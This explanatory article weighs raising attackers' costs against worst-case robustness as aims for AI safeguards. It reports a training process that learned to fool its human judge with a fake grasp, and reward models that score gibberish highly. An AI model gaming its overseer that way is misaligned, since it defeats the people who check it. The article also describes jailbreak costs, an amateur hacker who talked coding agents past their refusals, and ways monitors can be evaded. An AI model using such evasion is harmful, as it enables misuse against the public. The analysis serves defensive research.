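# Raising the cost of misuse versus worst-case robustness as goals for defending AI models

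## Two goals for defending a model against adversaries

In AI safety, an adversary is a person or process that searches for inputs on which an AI model behaves badly. Examples include a fraudster who wants a chatbot's help and a training algorithm that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour that only looks good. Defenders can pursue two goals. The cost-raising goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers gain or can afford. Worst-case robustness is the goal of building a system that no input within a stated set can push into unacceptable failure, however hard anyone searches. Some researchers think that aligning advanced AI, or getting it to do what its developers intend, requires something close to worst-case robustness.

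### A criminal and a training process

In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS reported on the working files of an amateur hacker. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* says he ran more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and used them to break into at least fourteen companies. The models behind these agents are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's servers, so the developer can screen requests and close accounts. Claude objected to his requests nine times and Codex once, and he got past the objections with almost no effort. Later he had Claude rank his victims by the ransom he could realistically collect. There is no evidence that he made any money. He came closest when he found a wallet holding about $4 million in bitcoin, but the file with its keys was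 encrypted.

He was an unskilled criminal, but he did compare payoffs, so making his crime harder or more expensive might have deterred him. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes two similar cases, a large extortion operation that used Claude Code and a seller of AI-generated ransomware who had only basic coding skills.

The other kind of adversary arises during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions training processes that learned to fool the people judging them, for instance by appearing to grasp an object without grasping it. A person scores each attempt, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. A convincing fake scores as well as a real grasp, so the algorithm reinforces both.

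The person in this example is an overseer, a human or model whose judgement trains or checks another AI system. For language models the overseer is often a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings and can score far more outputs than people could read. Reward models make mistakes that training can exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that they give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In this second case, ordinary training finds these mistakes without anyone setting out to cheat or paying for an attack.

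### Safeguards, attacks and how researchers measure them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the contest over refusal training to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes, are harder to defend because users can remove the safeguards.

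Jailbreaks resemble an older kind of attack on image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, it labelled the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Carlini sees the same gap in language models. He says it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned on ordinary questions, but alignment researchers want a model that is aligned in the worst case.

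A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can access, what they can spend and what they want. Research on adversarial images mostly settled on a severe one, in which the attacker has full access to the model and can alter any pixel. Carlini suspects that this may have been too hard a problem. In a threat model for a hosted chatbot, the attacker might have only a text box, a few hundred dollars and an account the developer can close. A defence can work under the chatbot's threat model and fail under the severe one, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated threat model.

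The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed under a stated budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, because a mistake on any other input might show that the model lacked the ability to do the task rather than that it was easy to attack.

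This rate leaves out effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other resists nine attempts before complying on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although one took ten times the work. Attack cost fills the gap: it is what an attacker spends, in money, expert time, queries or compute, to reach a stated success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it in computing operations. If R(n) is the share of attacks that succeed within n queries, and C(n) is the average compute spent by then, the cost of reaching success rate t is

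C(n) at the smallest n for which R(n) ≥ t.

In their data, three methods of attack all reached 100% success within ten queries against a base model without safety training. But reaching 50% success took about 59 trillion operations with the method that needed the most, and about 9 trillion with the one that needed the least.

How an evaluator chooses the attack matters as much as how the evaluator counts. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or adjusted to its responses. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports gave the defences' failure rates as near zero. Carlini describes a similar case involving an image defence from a leading security conference. Its inventors' own attack did not lower the classifier's accuracy, but when Carlini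 changed one character of their code, accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to 5% under attack.

Adversarial training turns attacks into a defence: developers find inputs on which a model fails, train the model on them, and repeat. In each round of the version that Howe and colleagues used on text classifiers, they

1. attacked the current model to produce 200 new adversarial examples,
2. added these to a pool from earlier rounds, and
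3. trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But the gain depended on the threat model. In training for a spam-detection task, the adversarial text came at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues moved it to the beginning, models of every size lost most of their protection.

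### Stating the goals precisely

Take a threat model that lists the realistic attackers. Attacker *a* can spend at most B(a) and values a success at V(a). Attack *k* costs this attacker C(a, k) and succeeds with probability p(a, k). A defence meets the cost-raising goal if there is no attacker and no attack for which both of these hold:

- C(a, k) ≤ B(a), so the attack is affordable;
- p(a, k) × V(a) > C(a, k), so the attack is worthwhile.

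A defence that aims to raise the cost of misuse can leave inputs that make the model fail, even many of them, as long as every route to them demands too many resources for someone in the attacker's position. Ehghaghi and colleagues explicitly set aside perfect robustness in favour of "raising the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors". They take the idea from classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs to breach it.

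For worst-case robustness, let X be a stated set of inputs, H(x) the harm that follows when the system receives input x, and b a stated bound. The system is robust if

max H(x) < b, taken over all x in X.

The formula has no term for an attacker, a budget or a probability. How strict it is depends on the choice of X and b. For an image classifier, X might be every picture within a small distance of a given photograph, and b might rule out any wrong label. For broader systems, researchers often choose a looser bound. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It accepts lesser failures, such as when others can always trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade. In its toy example, someone puts misleading stickers on road signs, and a self-driving car circles the block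 but does not crash. This standard is weaker than the formula because the word "practically" makes it depend partly on the resources an attack would take.

The two goals also call for different evidence. One bad input refutes a claim of worst-case robustness, but a search that finds none does not prove it, because the greatest harm found by any search is only a lower bound on the maximum. Howe and colleagues warn against trusting a model just because it resists today's best attacks, since future attackers can run their attacks for longer. Carlini still thinks attacks are a good way to estimate the worst case, since a failure that a determined adversary cannot produce is unlikely to happen by chance.

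A defence can meet the cost-raising goal without being robust in the worst case. Suppose a hosted model refuses to write letters for an investment fraud unless the request uses one odd phrasing. Finding that phrasing takes an expert 50 hours at $100 an hour, or $5,000. The letters would then take $2,000 from victims before the developer closed the account. Anyone who paid for the search would lose $3,000, so the defence meets the cost-raising goal. Now let X be all text prompts and let b be $500 of harm. The odd phrasing is in X and causes four times the permitted harm, so the system is not robust in the worst case.

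Whether misuse is worth its cost can change even if the model doesn't. If ten fraudsters shared the phrasing and split the cost of finding it, each would pay $500 for a return of $2,000. If a reward model had a comparable flaw, a training run that was already going to try millions of outputs might come across it without any extra searching.

Worst-case robustness does not guarantee that misuse is costly either. A system whose worst input does $400 of harm meets the $500 bound, but if that input takes ten minutes to find and earns the attacker $400, people will use it often.

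### Where the disagreement lies

The goal a defender needs depends on who the adversary is, whether the adversary weighs the effort and expense of an attack against what it would gain, and how many failures the defender can tolerate.

An adversary outside the developer's control is usually a person or group with an account and limited money and time. In training, the adversary is the optimization process itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that this process may be "relatively stupid". It can still succeed, because it makes a great many attempts and builds on the ones the overseer scores highly.

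A fraudster who finds a model too expensive to break can give up or turn to another tool. A training algorithm can't do either, and keeps optimizing for the score until the run ends. The important factor in training is optimization pressure, or how hard the search pushes towards outputs that the overseer scores highly. Some human attackers fall between the two. For a group that wants destruction more than profit, V(a) may be so large that almost any attack is worthwhile, and the defence then depends only on whether the group can afford the attack.

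How many failures a developer can accept depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Developers tolerate some cybercrime and deal with part of it afterwards. Anthropic, for example, based one analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. But even one success with a dangerous pathogen might be unacceptable. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company said that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it gave them less stringent safeguards. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has tightened the restrictions. So even against human attackers, developers may be able to accept fewer failures as models improve.

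Ehghaghi and colleagues lean towards raising the cost of misuse, as do developers of hosted models in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupts malicious operations and uses what it learns to strengthen its safeguards, an approach that assumes some attempts will get through. In its agenda, FAR.AI leans towards worst-case robustness for alignment, because most alignment proposals rely on helper models that the system in training could exploit. Other alignment researchers reply that an overseer can have flaws as long as people correct it often enough.

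Researchers can believe that alignment needs robustness without expecting to achieve it. In its agenda, FAR.AI is more hopeful about alignment methods that still work when some of their components are vulnerable. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require them to solve adversarial examples first.

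## How raising an attacker's costs prevents misuse

### The work factor

Someone with enough time can open almost any lock, so designers of locks, ciphers and computer systems compare the effort a break-in takes, called the work factor, with the effort their likely attackers can put in.

Claude Shannon described a mathematical version of this idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He considered ciphers that an eavesdropper could always solve in principle by trying every key, and defined W(N) as the average work, in hours of labour, needed to find the key from N letters of coded text. A cipher is good enough in practice if W(N) stays so high that the eavesdropper never finds the key, or finds it only after the message is out of date.

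A defense should be judged by how much work the best attack requires. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has so many possible keys that a machine testing a million per second would need trillions of years. But some letters are much more common than others in English, so counting how often each one appears in about 200 letters of coded text cuts the number of plausible keys by a factor of about a trillion. Shannon therefore wanted designers to maximize the work required by an enemy's easiest attack. He warned that many ciphers built to resist all the known methods were later broken by new ones. The same caution applies to jailbreaks, because measurements of how much work they require cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

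In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed a principle from analysts of physical security called the work factor, which compares the cost of getting around a security mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. For example, a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second can try them all in under half a second.

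They thought the rule applied imperfectly to computers. An intruder often can't defeat a protection mechanism by trying every possibility, and instead waits for a hardware failure or looks for a programming error. It is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Jailbreaking a model is more like looking for a programming error than guessing a password. Attackers have no complete list of possible attacks to work through, so researchers have to estimate the effort required by experiment.

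Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed a simpler alternative to prevention: making sure the owner finds out about a break-in. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet. Computer systems rarely used this approach in 1975 because a clever intruder could erase the traces. It is more promising for a hosted AI model, since the developer keeps the record of every conversation on its own servers.

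The work factor leaves out what the attacker stands to gain, which security economists include. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simple model of a criminal who wants money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit. This helps to explain why criminals favour widely used software. Breaking a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attacks on the smaller program are less likely to be profitable.

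### When a jailbreak pays for itself

A universal jailbreak also takes a lot of effort to develop but can then be used many times. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with AI developers, Davies says that universal jailbreaks let users carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. He compares them to a recipe. Someone running a fraud needs the model to keep cooperating, so a single toxic answer is of little use to them.

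The attacker's calculation has six terms:

- C is the fixed cost of finding a universal jailbreak.
- n is the number of times the attacker can use it before the developer patches it.
- q is the chance that a use works.
- v is the value of a success to the attacker.
- c is the cost of each use, such as the price of the queries.
- L is the expected loss from getting caught.

One use brings in qv on average and costs c, so it earns qv − c. All n uses together earn n(qv − c), and out of this the attacker has to cover the search and the expected loss. The attack pays if

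n(qv − c) > C + L.

This applies the test in the definition of the cost-raising goal, whether an attack is worthwhile, to an attack that someone repeats. Dividing by qv − c gives the number of uses at which the attacker breaks even. If qv is no greater than c, no use makes a profit, so the attack is never worthwhile, however long the jailbreak lasts.

Suppose half of all uses of a jailbreak work (q = 0.5), each success is worth $2 (v = $2), each use costs five cents (c = $0.05), and the attacker does not fear getting caught (L = 0). Each use then earns 95 cents on average. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of C, the upfront cost of a jailbreak: $58 for the least protected frontier model tested, and a lower bound of $14,200 where the search found no universal jailbreak. The attacker would need 62 uses to recover $58 and 14,948 to recover $14,200.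 At 1,000 uses a day, the first would take about an hour and a half and the second about fifteen days.

The other values are invented, and the result depends heavily on v, the value of a success. If a success were worth $200 instead of $2, the expensive jailbreak would pay for itself after 143 uses. A safeguard that makes spam unprofitable may therefore do nothing to prevent a fraud that takes a large sum from each victim.

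### How safeguards change the calculation

Suppose the jailbreak lasts for 20,000 uses and the other values stay the same. The attacker then makes a profit of $4,800 with the $14,200 jailbreak and $18,942 with the $58 one. The table gives the attacker's profit if the developer makes one change at a time.

| Change by the developer | Profit with the $14,200 jailbreak | Profit with the $58 jailbreak |
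|---|---|---|
| None | $4,800 | $18,942 |
| Stronger classifiers double C | −$9,400 | $18,884 |
| Stronger classifiers cut q from 0.5 to 0.3 | −$3,200 | $10,942 |
| Faster patching halves n | −$4,700 | $9,442 |
| Account bans raise L to $5,000 | −$200 | $13,942 |

Any one of these changes would make the expensive jailbreak unprofitable, but not the cheap one. Doubling the cost of a $58 jailbreak adds only $58 to the attacker's expenses. Patching alone would stop its use only if the developer blocked it within 61 uses.

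Stronger classifiers make a working jailbreak harder to find, which raises C, and may also block some of the attempts that use it, which lowers q. With these values, a classifier that lowered q to 2.5% would make the business unprofitable, because a use would then bring in no more than the five cents it costs.

Patching is more effective when the search was expensive. An attacker who has spent $14,200 must use the jailbreak thousands of times to recover the money, and each use gives the developer a chance to notice it. If monitoring flags one use in a thousand, it will flag about fifteen uses of the expensive jailbreak before it breaks even, but has only about a 6% chance of flagging the cheap one in time. However, a patch reduces n only if it also covers close variants. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to get around it with an hour's work, however much the first jailbreak cost.

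Account bans raise L, especially when the attacker can't easily get another account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defence that tracks each user's behaviour over time, but acknowledges that a determined attacker could escape it by rotating accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to get. It also notes that, judging by published reports of misuse, monitoring and banning accounts still works against some sophisticated campaigns.

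The price of a new account can determine whether misuse is profitable. Suppose the developer bans each account after 20 uses on average. If a replacement costs $1, bans add five cents to the cost of each use, and the expensive jailbreak pays for itself after 15,778 uses instead of 14,948. If identity checks raise that price to $20, bans add a dollar per use. The attacker was earning 95 cents per use, so even the $58 jailbreak would lose money on every use.

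### Attackers who do not want money

Only a lack of money or skill will stop someone who wants to kill people for a cause. If a plan needs n uses of a jailbreak, and the group can spend B, it can afford the attack when

C + nc ≤ B.

This is the work factor as Saltzer and Schroeder described it, which compares the attacker's costs with the attacker's resources and ignores profit. A plan that needs 200 uses of the $14,200 jailbreak would cost $14,210 in total, including queries. A fraudster limited to 200 uses would earn $190 after paying for the queries, but would lose $14,010 after also paying for the jailbreak. An ideological group with $20,000 could still afford the plan. If it had only $10,000, the safeguard would stop it too.

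An attacker's budget is a poor measure of its skill. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has their software for generating and testing jailbreaks, so their cost estimates don't cover a group that would have to build its own tools or hire someone. Such a group might fail even with $20,000 to spend. It might also find a working jailbreak online for free, in which case the cost C is close to zero and the budget hardly matters.

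The threat of prison may not deter a terrorist, but an arrest can still interrupt the plan if it comes before the model has given enough help. A fraudster, by contrast, treats L as a business expense to set against income.

Developers can estimate how much a safeguard slows people down without knowing their motives. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk acceptably low. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red team members, acting as attackers, try to get the model to fulfil them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It then adjusts these curves for separately tested measures, such as account bans, and extrapolates the trend.

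The developer uses the result to argue that the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold. This method works better than the break-even formula for attackers who don't care about profit, because it measures how much help they can get in the time they have. It still depends on a red team that resembles the real attackers. Experts may get past the safeguards in hours when a novice would take months, and a team working for a few weeks may miss what a patient group would find.

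### Other routes to the same help

An attacker can choose among several models, so a developer that makes its own model harder to attack may only send him to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by FAR.AI, describes what follows a refusal as a race in which the attacker tries one model after another until he settles for something less severe, attracts enough attention for security staff to catch him, or finds a model he can break. Whether raising his costs prevents misuse therefore depends largely on how hard it is to break the weakest frontier models he can reach.

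Ehghaghi and colleagues also assume that attackers choose by return on investment, so they want defenders to raise the cost floor. But a developer can raise the floor only for its own model. If two models give equally good help and one costs $58 to jailbreak, a well-informed criminal would choose that one whether the other costs $14,200 or $14 million.

The models may not be equally good, however. Suppose a success with the weaker model is worth only $1, because its phishing emails fool fewer people, while a success with the stronger one is still worth $2. Each use of the weaker model then earns 45 cents. Over 20,000 uses, the attacker makes $8,942 with the weaker model and $4,800 with the stronger one, so he chooses the weaker. He would make more by breaking the stronger model only if he expected more than 28,284 uses. The stronger model's safeguards have prevented the extra harm he could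 have done with it, but not the harm he can do with the weaker model.

A terrorist can't switch to a weaker model if that model can't help with his plan at all, so the stronger model's safeguards protect against anything only it can do. That protection is gone once a poorly safeguarded model becomes capable enough to help.

An open-weight model can be an attacker's easiest route. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that the developer of a hosted model can monitor users, limit their usage and revoke their access. The developer loses those powers when it publishes the weights. Users can run the model on their own computers, remove its safety training and train it further for their task. In the formula, only the attacker's computing budget then limits n, and L no longer includes the risk that the developer catches the attacker.

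Substitution also affects honest customers. A biology student might trigger a safeguard by accident and temporarily lose access. One commenter on the forum LessWrong imagined such a student switching to a competitor with laxer rules, perhaps at a higher price. Developers who fear losing customers this way have a reason to weaken their safeguards.

### How many harmful queries are too many

The attacker's costs determine how much misuse there will be, but the developer also needs to know how much misuse it can accept. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt (2024) approached this question by counting queries. He claimed that the developer of a hosted model could probably prevent catastrophic misuse even if the model was no harder to jailbreak than Claude 2 or GPT-4.

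Greenblatt thought a developer could tolerate missing more harmful queries in cybercrime than in bioterrorism. Thousands of people already work as hackers for pay, so unless a model is far better than they are, it mainly makes their labour cheaper. Criminals would then need a great many queries to do great harm. He suggested that keeping the number of cybercrime queries below 100,000 might be enough to keep damages below $100 million.

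Those two numbers imply an average of $1,000 in damage per query. He did not derive that average from data, and the tolerable number of queries is inversely proportional to it. At $10 per query a developer could let 10 million through, but at $100,000 only 1,000. The damage to victims also differs from v, the attacker's gain. A hacker who causes $1,000 of disruption for every $2 he earns may be easy to deter, but he does a lot of harm if deterrence fails.

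The case of the amateur hacker who used coding agents to break into at least fourteen companies provides a rough check. He needed more than 1,000 sessions, or about 70 per company. If each session counts as one query, 100,000 queries would be enough to break into about 1,400 companies, and total damages would stay under $100 million only if the average loss was below about $71,000. If each session contains 20 queries, 100,000 queries would be enough for about 70 companies, and the average loss could be as high as $1.4 million. These figures come from only one hacker, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a query, especially now that a coding agent can take many steps after a single instruction.

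A few hundred queries to a model could be enough to enable catastrophic bioterrorism. Greenblatt considered a small group without top experts, which would get stuck working alone and need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. His first precaution was to remove sensitive biology from the main model's training data. A separate model would serve customers who needed it, and several other models would monitor its conversations. Staff would check the most suspicious queries, and the developer would ban users it caught and report them to the authorities.

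Suppose that the staff can check the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, that this catches any given bioterrorism query only 5% of the time, and that the group needs 100 queries. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer has about a 99.4% chance of catching the group before it finishes. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it shows that a system that misses 95% of individual queries can still be very likely to stop a plan that needs 100 of them.

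The chance of catching the group depends heavily on the number of queries, falling to 79% with 30 queries and 40% with 10. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might help mainly by giving an occasional very good answer, in which case 1 to 30 queries would be dangerous. He doubted this, but said that he was not a biosecurity expert and that the argument might depend on this point. The question has become more important since 2024 because Anthropic can no longer say that its models are well below the point where they could meaningfully help with dangerous biological research.

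The calculation also assumes that each query gives the developer an independent chance to catch the group. A universal jailbreak could break that assumption, because an attacker who evades the monitors once may be able to evade them the same way every time. Suppose half of all groups have a method that the monitors never detect, while the rest face a 10% chance of detection per query. The average chance per query is still 5%, but over 100 queries the developer catches only about half of the groups. Greenblatt agreed that his plan would fail against someone who could consistently get past both the main model and its monitors. He hoped this would be very hard, since users could not practise for long without getting banned. But they could practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models, and he wanted red teams to try that.

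Bans are also weaker if the developer doesn't know who its users are. A group that spread 100 queries over 20 accounts would probably lose four or five accounts and still get most of its answers. The 99.4% figure holds only if catching one account leads to the people behind it, which requires identity checks. Greenblatt expected these checks to be harder to impose for cybercrime, because the developer would have to apply them to its main product. For cybercrime, he proposed estimating the total number of harmful queries and the likely damage, and requiring identification if the damage passed a threshold.

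A safeguard that stops 99.4% of groups may not be enough if many groups try. With 200 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt proposed that the developer react early, by shutting the service down or making its monitoring much more reliable if more than three investigations into attempted bioweapons were open at once. This works well if the groups act one after another, since the chance that any of the first four gets through is about 2%. It works badly if many groups start at about the same time or if investigations take months to open.

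The checking also takes staff time. If the biology model received a million queries a day, 0.1% would be 1,000 queries, and checking them at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day. More robust monitors would catch more misuse for the same labour, so even a plan that tolerates jailbreaks benefits from progress on robustness.

Greenblatt excluded open-weight models from the argument because their developers can't monitor or ban users. A commenter who worked on evaluations of biological risk replied that these models were the hard part of the problem. Another said that hosted models might one day surpass human experts at tasks such as finding toxic substances. A few answers from such a model might be dangerous, and states that could otherwise hire their own experts would have a reason to attack it. Greenblatt agreed, though he thought AI might have transformed the world by then. He worried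 about one exception, a specialized system for designing drugs or proteins that could do most of the work by itself. He suggested having a person screen every request to such a system, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

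## What it costs to break frontier safeguards

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. The experts work with the developers but act as attackers, looking for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's protection against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's protection took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new jailbreak.

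If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the price of breaking the safeguards rose from about $17 to $700. A group with a few thousand dollars could still afford that if it found an expert to hire. Skill is probably the bigger obstacle, since AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff.

The comparison covers only two systems and one kind of misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most, so it can't show how fast safeguards are improving in general. The attack cost was about forty times higher for the second system than for the first, but neither system achieved worst-case robustness. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

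### A price in dollars

Timm and colleagues measured the monetary cost of breaking safeguards. In June and July 2026 they combined 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Software put together 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They targeted hosted models from four developers.

Timm and colleagues wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for specific technical content with few harmless uses, and half state a harmful aim openly. Trying every candidate on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they filtered the candidates in three stages:

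1. Each candidate faced 8 requests per domain. It advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. Those still left faced all 72 requests. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. It should lose few good candidates, because a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8.

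| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random candidates worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, so someone equally experienced could expect to break it on the first or second try. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both groups did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently.

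The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attempt counted as a success only if it passed all three. When Timm and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand, they found that this procedure counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. A jailbreak that always worked would score about 76%, barely above the threshold.

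In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail to count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, because the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the judges' misses may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models.

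### How Timm and colleagues estimated the cost

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 average by dividing what they spent on random search against Grok 4.5 by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. Each jailbreak worked in at least one domain, but not necessarily in more.

A real attacker could stop after one success. The 63 jailbreaks may also include many versions of the same idea, which makes the model look easier to break than it is. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who wants only one universal jailbreak in a given domain. This attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, he tests the candidate on up to 103 requests, and he stops at the first candidate that passes. The limit is 103 because that many requests are enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works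 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates.

The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

Suppose 10% of candidates pass the first test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If 20 candidates in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, he expects to try 50 to find one that does. At 20 cents per attempt, the search costs $175. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and it rises as they overlap. A factor of 1.5 would raise the cost to about $263.

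The estimate depends heavily on how the attacker searches. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this method gives $206, but an attacker who skips the quick test and tries every candidate on 103 requests would pay $954. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for the same model and domain. The highest estimate is about forty times the lowest, although the safeguards are the same. All three estimates place Grok 4.5 well below the two strongest models, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

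### Why "more than $14,200" is a lower bound

If a search finds nothing, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues avoid this with the rule of three. When n random trials all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 failed candidates, that limit is about one in 333, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least 333 candidates, which Timm and colleagues price at $14,200.

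The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If exactly three in every 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

The bound also depends on how much testing the researchers did. If they had tried 2,000 random candidates without success, the bound would have roughly doubled, although the model would be no safer. Random search found nothing in biology for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so all four have the same $14,200 bound, but that doesn't show that they are equally well protected.

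More importantly, the bound doesn't cover other ways of searching. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust models. This limitation matters for GPT-5.5. Neither the random nor the expert-guided candidates included a universal jailbreak for it, but AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

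A test for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrower ones that still have consequences. In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to make Claude Fable 5 identify a few known software flaws and, once, write code that exploited such a flaw. The US Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from the model, according to the security company F5 (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, while objecting that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal. Users regained access on 1 July, after a fix for the jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Timm and colleagues tested the model about two weeks later, so their result doesn't describe the safeguards it launched with.

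### Why protection is so uneven

AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much work developers put into building and testing defences and which products they protect. It found little sign that more capable models are harder to attack by default. Timm and colleagues note that the two developers with the strongest results, Anthropic and OpenAI, had been improving layered defences for about a year.

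Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*) that developers react differently when FAR.AI reports a severe universal jailbreak. One company treats it as a top priority, while another replies, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap."

Even a single developer may protect one domain much better than another. AISI's experts often found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other harmful requests than for biological misuse. Timm and colleagues' results for the two weaker models show a similar gap. The table gives the cost of finding a jailbreak for an attacker who uses the quick test, and the share of technical requests that the developer's system blocked before the model could answer. The researchers measured that share without jailbreaks.

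| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97% | more than $14,200 | 81% | more than $14,200 |
| Chemical | 3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Both developers screen biology requests far more than any others, but blocking doesn't fully explain how much a domain costs to break. Grok 4.5's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests, and chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only 3% of them, yet the search found no universal jailbreak in chemistry. Its other layers, such as refusal training or checks on the answer, presumably provided most of the protection.

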